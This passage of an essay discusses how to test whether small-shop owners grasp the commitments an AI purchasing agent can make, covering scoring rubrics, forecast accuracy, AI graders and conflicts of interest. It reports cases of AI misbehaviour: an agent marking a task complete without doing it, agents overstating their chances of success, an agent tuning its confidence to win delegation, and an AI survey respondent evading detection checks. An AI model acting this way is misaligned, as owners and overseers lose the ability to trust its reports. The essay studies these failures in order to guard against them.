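| Application to a new case | "A supplier offers a discount if the shop takes $1,800 of lamps a month for three years. What could the agent do before you hear about it?" | "It would have to ask me. That's far more than $2,000." (0) | "It could say yes. Each order is under the limit, so it could commit me to nearly $65,000." (2) |
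| Appreciation | "If you didn't want those lamps, what would the contract mean for your own shop?" | "Nothing much. That sort of thing happens to careless people." (0) | "I keep about $9,000 spare. Five months of those orders would use it up, and I couldn't buy my Christmas stock." (2) |
| Compounding | "Suppose that every week the agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake that binds the shop, whatever happened in earlier weeks. How likely is at least one in a year?" | "Two per cent. It's tiny." (0) | "More likely than not. Maybe two in three." (2) |
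| Irreversibility | "It's month ten. The agent has agreed to the lamp contract, which takes three months' notice to end, and you want to run everything yourself again. What could you take back, what would it cost, and who would still know how?" | "I'd switch it off and carry on as before." (0) | "I can stop the agent that day, but three more months of lamps will cost me $5,400, and I can't unsend its emails. Amit does the ordering now and he's leaving in spring, so he'd better write down how he does it." (2) |

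Ruth can see the page while she answers, so the recognition question shows only that she can find a line and read it. It is still useful, because an owner who gets it wrong may have poor eyesight or little English, and her other answers will then reflect that more than her understanding of the agent.

In the weak answer on the three-year contract, Ruth reads the limit correctly but assumes that it applies to the total. An owner who says that the agent could accept, but can't explain why the limit doesn't stop it, gets 1 point. The interviewer can then ask what would happen if the monthly order were $2,100, in which case the agent would have to check with the owner first. An owner who has only learned that "it can agree to anything" will get this version wrong. Verí warns that people can easily be coached to recognize the right vocabulary, and suggests scenarios like this one, in which one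 premise changes partway through.

If Ruth misreads the contract, the interviewer should correct her before moving on. Otherwise the mistake would also spoil her answers about appreciation and irreversibility.

A strong answer on appreciation need not be gloomy. If an owner has $200,000 in the bank and could sell that many lamps in a week, she deserves 2 points for saying so, because she too has connected the contract with her own affairs. The scorer needs to see the shop's accounts to tell whether she is bluffing. If an owner sounds confident but gives no reason, the interviewer should ask for one, since the owner may only be hopeful.

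The exact answer to the compounding question is 1 − 0.98^52, or about 65%. Anything from about 50% to 80% could earn full marks, because Ruth would sensibly take the same precautions at either end of that range. An owner earns 1 point if she multiplies 2% by 52, gets 104% and concludes that a mistake is certain, because she has seen that the risk mounts up.

This question covers only repeated risk. A longer version of the test would also include a case of errors that compound, such as an agent that starts by ordering $1,000 of goods and orders 10% more each month. The $2,000 limit would not stop it until the ninth month, when it would already have spent about $11,400, compared with $8,000 if the orders had stayed level.

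An owner must get all three parts of the month-ten question right to earn 2 points. People will probably miss the last part most often, since no authorization page mentions Amit. Ruth can also do more about that part beforehand than about the other two.

The interviewer should report five separate scores, because a total of 8 out of 10 could hide an owner's belief that she can undo the whole arrangement by flipping a switch. Anyone who uses the test to make decisions would have to require a pass on some questions.

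### Checking that the test measures grasp

Asking people whether the test looks right is the easiest way to check it, but also the least useful. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, 80% of the people who vetted the quiz agreed that it sufficiently assessed comprehension, although eleven of its twelve questions were factual.

Researchers would need to show that the scores reflect more than memory or general ability. They could have half of the owners answer without the page, to see how much the scores depend on remembering it, and put the same questions to people who have never seen it. Every owner would also take short tests of arithmetic, reading and general knowledge of AI. Verí suggests the 12-question AICOS-S for testing AI knowledge, though its norms come from German-speaking adults and may not suit other countries.

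Suppose the owners' scores correlate at 0.5 with the accuracy of their later predictions about the agent. If arithmetic skill correlates at 0.6 with both, the correlation that remains after controlling for arithmetic is (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²), or about 0.22. A five-minute arithmetic quiz would therefore have provided much of the test's predictive value.

Owners who have used an agent for a year should also do better than beginners. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) studied people who had never used one and found that they generally did not know what to expect when they sent it a prompt, and worked out how it behaved from what happened next. But the software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied mostly understood what they could see, such as an agent's outputs and the changes it made, so an owner whose agent has never made an expensive mistake may have grown more confident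 without learning anything about undoing one. Comparing owners who have had to get out of a contract with owners who have not would be a better test. These groups will differ in other ways too, so researchers should also follow some beginners through their first year.

The owner should be retested about two weeks after the first test and before the agent starts work, because once the agent is working, a changed answer may only mean that the owner has learned something. The retest needs new numbers. The compounding question, for example, could use a 3% monthly risk, which comes to about 31% over a year, so an owner who has memorized "two in three" will get it wrong.

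Two people should score every open answer without seeing each other's marks. Suppose they sort 100 answers into strong and not strong, each calls 70 of them strong, and they agree on 80. They would agree on about 58 by chance, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52, which is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The scorers would then need to discuss the 20 answers they disagreed on and write clearer rules.

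### Forecasts checked against the logs

An owner could pass all these checks and still be wrong about her agent. To find out, researchers can ask her beforehand how likely certain events are in the first three months, and then look at what the agent did. The events must be ones that records can settle:

- The agent agrees to a contract that lasts more than a year.
- Ruth tries to cancel an order that the agent has placed.
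- A supplier refuses a cancellation or charges for it.

Studies of what goes wrong are a good source of further events. For example, *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies delegation failures and examines whether agents use their authority as users expect.

Suppose Ruth puts the chance of a contract longer than a year at 10%, and in week seven the agent signs one for three years. Her *Brier score* for this forecast is the squared gap between the probability she gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

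(0.10 − 1)² = 0.81

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. If Ruth had said 70%, she would have scored 0.09. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, so an owner who averages more than that would have done better by always saying 50%.

The Brier score dates from 1950 and is one of the *proper scoring rules* that *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) describes as a long tradition in forecasting. Under such a rule, people get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If Ruth believes the chance is 70% and reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If she reports 100% to sound decisive, her expected score is 0.30, which is worse. She therefore has a reason not to let hope affect her estimate.

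An owner's score needs a baseline. In *rTaste* (2026), a study of AI agents that plan research, the agents forecast whether events registered in advance would happen. Their Brier score was 0.192, better than the 0.240 from simply using how often such events occurred elsewhere. But an AI model that saw only the original paper and the registered plans did about as well, so the agents' extra reading had not measurably helped them. The test should likewise compare Ruth's forecasts with those of a stranger who has read the authorization page but knows nothing about her shop. If the stranger does equally well, Ruth may have read the page carefully, but her forecasts are no evidence that she understands how the agent will behave in her own business.

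Ten forecasts would be too few to judge one owner, unless she is badly wrong. If each event has a 65% chance of happening, an owner who knows this and says 65% can expect an average score of 0.2275, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. With ten independent forecasts, luck alone typically moves the average by about 0.045, twice the difference between those scores. It would take about 160 forecasts to see the difference clearly. An owner who says 2% for the same events can expect a score of about 0.62, and ten forecasts will usually be enough to reveal her error. The method is therefore suited to assessing groups of owners, or to detecting gross errors by a single owner.

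The agent's logs are not always a reliable record of what happened. *MiniCorp* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that ran an online seller. One agent asked another to pause some out-of-stock listings. The second sent a long reply full of data and marked the task complete without pausing any of them. Researchers should therefore check the logs against bank statements, suppliers' confirmations and the email account. They should also note when the owner steps in. If Ruth forecasts an unwanted order and cancels it before the supplier sees it, she should not lose marks for the forecast.

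### Having an AI score the answers

Two trained people can score a few hundred interviews for a study, but they could not score one for every shop that starts using an AI agent. An AI system could do so cheaply, if it scores accurately. There is little direct evidence on its accuracy, because most work on AI and consent has concerned other tasks. Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, found 33 studies published between 2020 and 2025. Eighteen were about educating patients, ten about writing consent documents and five about helping to obtain consent. The review has no category for scoring patients' own explanations.

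Interest in it has grown since. *Large Language Models in Informed Consent* (Bierer, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists it among seven uses of language models, together with *teach-back*, in which a patient explains in her own words what she has just heard. *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry* (Thakkar, Bhattu and Desai, 2026) proposes that AI score dental patients' teach-back. The evidence for this is indirect, since none of the dental studies reviewed had a structured way to score comprehension.

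*Scoring Physician Risk Communication in Prostate Cancer Using Large Language Models* tested the AI model GPT-4o on a similar task, rating from 0 to 5 how precisely doctors had described risks to their patients. With worked examples and a scoring guide, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators as well as they agreed with each other. But a doctor's sentence about the chance of incontinence is easier to score than Ruth's answer about Amit, because the scorer doesn't need to know anything about the doctor's life.

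Agreement between AI and human graders on exams varies widely. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) cites a review in which weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) mentions a classroom trial with 191 students in which AI and human scores were not significantly correlated. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) describes agreement in its title as "specific to model, prompt and institution". A figure from one exam therefore can't be carried over to an interview about supplier contracts.

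The most effective remedy seems to be a scoring guide written for the specific question. *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade legal answers, finds that this improves agreement between automatic and human graders more than anything else. For the month-ten question, graders might check whether the owner named something that stays in force after the agent stops, gave a cost that follows from the notice period, and named a person who could do the work or admitted that there was nobody.

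AI scorers also tend to avoid extreme ratings. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* reports that an AI judge agreed well with doctors on whether answers to patients were correct, but only weakly on how difficult the patients' questions were. On some scales, the judge gave the top rating much less often than the doctors did, which fits other evidence of this tendency. On a scale from 0 to 2, a scorer like that would give too many owners 1 point and make it harder to tell Ruth's strong answer from her weak one.

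Before relying on an AI scorer, researchers should have it mark a few hundred answers that two people have already marked, and check whether it agrees with each of them as well as they agree with each other. Some answers should come in pairs with the same content, one fluent and one halting, to check whether the AI rewards style. Others should be fluent but wrong. Researchers should also keep the model the same throughout a study, as *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends, because a new one may mark differently. Until researchers have run these tests, an AI could serve as an extra reader that flags doubtful marks for a person to check.

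### When nobody knows the right answer

The 2% in Ruth's compounding question is hypothetical, so 65% is the correct answer whatever her agent is really like. But she also needs some idea of the real risk, and for a new system there may be no figure to give her.

Developers could get a first estimate by running an agent through a simulated shop many times and counting the commitments that an owner would have refused. In *StoreBench* (2026), an agent runs a fictional clothes shop for between 30 and 365 simulated days, with 18 months of past orders and 40 vendors to buy from. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), an agent opens online stores, finds suppliers and negotiates prices. Counts from such simulations would miss anything the simulations leave out, such as a swindler who has studied how the agent replies.

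Short trials are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Suppose an agent completes 50 simulated weeks without a binding mistake. Its true risk could still be as high as 6% a week, because an agent with that risk would have 50 clean weeks about one time in 20. At that rate, the chance of at least one mistake in a year is 96%. To rule out the 2% weekly risk in Ruth's question with the same confidence, the developer would need about 149 clean weeks.

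A principal can't rely on an agent's own estimate of whether it will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had AI agents estimate their chances of completing tasks. Some agents that succeeded only 22% of the time predicted 77%. An agent that gave 77% for every task and succeeded at that 22% rate would have a Brier score of about 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%.

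When the rate is unknown, the scorer should give full marks to an owner who says so and has planned for it. Ruth might say, "There's no track record, so I'd set the limit at $200 for two months and read every contract myself." An owner who says "Nobody knows, so there's no point worrying" should get no marks, because she has no plan for the uncertainty.

### Answer keys that expire

A correct answer about how the agent behaves can become wrong if the company replaces the model, a supplier changes the ordering system the agent uses, or Ruth connects another account. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape what an agent does. Any of them can therefore make the answer key out of date without telling the person who wrote it.

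Some of the five questions will stay valid longer than others. The arithmetic of a 2% weekly risk will never change, and the three-year contract question stays valid as long as the authorization page does. Forecasts about the agent's conduct go out of date much sooner. Verí recommends keeping dated versions of questions that depend on a particular tool and reviewing them regularly. For Ruth's test, each such question should list the model's version, the connected tools and the date someone last checked the answer. If the model changes in month four, researchers should close the existing forecasts then and collect new ones.

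The interviewer can also ask about the problem directly: "If the company replaces the model in month four, what would you check?" An owner who says she would go back to approving every order for a couple of weeks shows an understanding that no fixed answer key could include.

### Answers that an AI wrote

Ruth could get excellent answers to all five questions from a chatbot, and probably from the agent she is about to authorize. Estimates of how often people use AI this way in online research seem to conflict. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants on a crowdsourcing platform said they had used AI on open questions. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 research participants with 712,930 pieces of work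 they had submitted, and found AI help in only 1%.

Most of the difference arises because the percentages measure different things. In the records that Sehgal and colleagues studied, 68% of the participants had used ChatGPT for a submission at least once, but most did so rarely, and 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases. The low rate is still not very reassuring for a consent test, because survey participants usually gain little by giving better answers, whereas an owner who has to pass a test before she can use an agent has an obvious reason to get help.

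The usual defences are weak. Of the AI-assisted submissions to studies that prohibited AI, all 60 with a recorded payment decision were paid. Multiple-choice questions offer no protection either, because about half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or exact answers. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch it.

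A conversation is harder to fake than a form. An interviewer on the telephone can ask which supplier Ruth would least like to be tied to, and why. For the arithmetic, banning a chatbot may be as artificial as taking away the page, since Ruth will have one at hand all year, so the interviewer can let her use a calculator or even a chatbot. A ban is much easier to justify for the other questions, because in week 30 nobody will prompt Ruth to ask whether a small monthly order is part of a three-year commitment. She will have to suspect it herself before a chatbot can help her.

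### Tests written by the seller

The company that sells the agent earns nothing from an owner who understands the risks and decides against it. If the company also writes the test, it can, without lying, choose easy questions, explain the answers just beforehand and allow unlimited attempts. On a reasonable-sounding test of five questions with three options each and a pass mark of three, someone who guesses blindly has a 21% chance of passing at the first attempt and a 51% chance within three attempts.

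The seller could also look at the results first and then choose the pass mark that makes its own design look best. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) compared several ways of presenting a privacy policy, using a six-question quiz with an 80% pass mark. It openly reported that the pattern of results changed with a different pass mark.

The agent may also have a reason to oversell. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an agent that earns money when a user delegates to it and can choose how confident to sound. In one of its experiments, the agent earned about 82% of what the best possible strategy would have earned. An agent in that position should not explain the risks to Ruth and then mark her answers.

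American reverse mortgages offer a partial precedent, because the borrower has to see a counsellor who is independent of the lender. For AI agents, an outside body could write the questions, keep a large bank of them secret and fix the pass marks before anyone takes the test. It would also need the agents' logs, which the seller usually holds, because without them it could not tell whether owners who passed later forecast their agents' behaviour better than owners who failed.

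### Consequences that the shops share

Suppose 300 lamp shops use the same agent, and it moves all of them to the cheapest of three suppliers. The other two close, and the remaining supplier raises its prices. As with the town's bookkeepers, this could happen even if every owner answered all five questions well.

An interviewer could still ask, "What might happen if every shop like yours used this agent?" But the answer should not count toward Ruth's score, because she has no separate outcome to compare it with.

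Researchers could ask all 300 owners how likely it is that at least two of the three suppliers will still be trading in two years, then calculate Brier scores once the two years are up. If nearly everyone had put the chance at 95% and fewer than two suppliers survived, the trade as a whole had missed something, however well each owner understood her own contract. It would make sense to ask a trade association or a competition authority the same question, since they could act on the answer while all three suppliers were still open.
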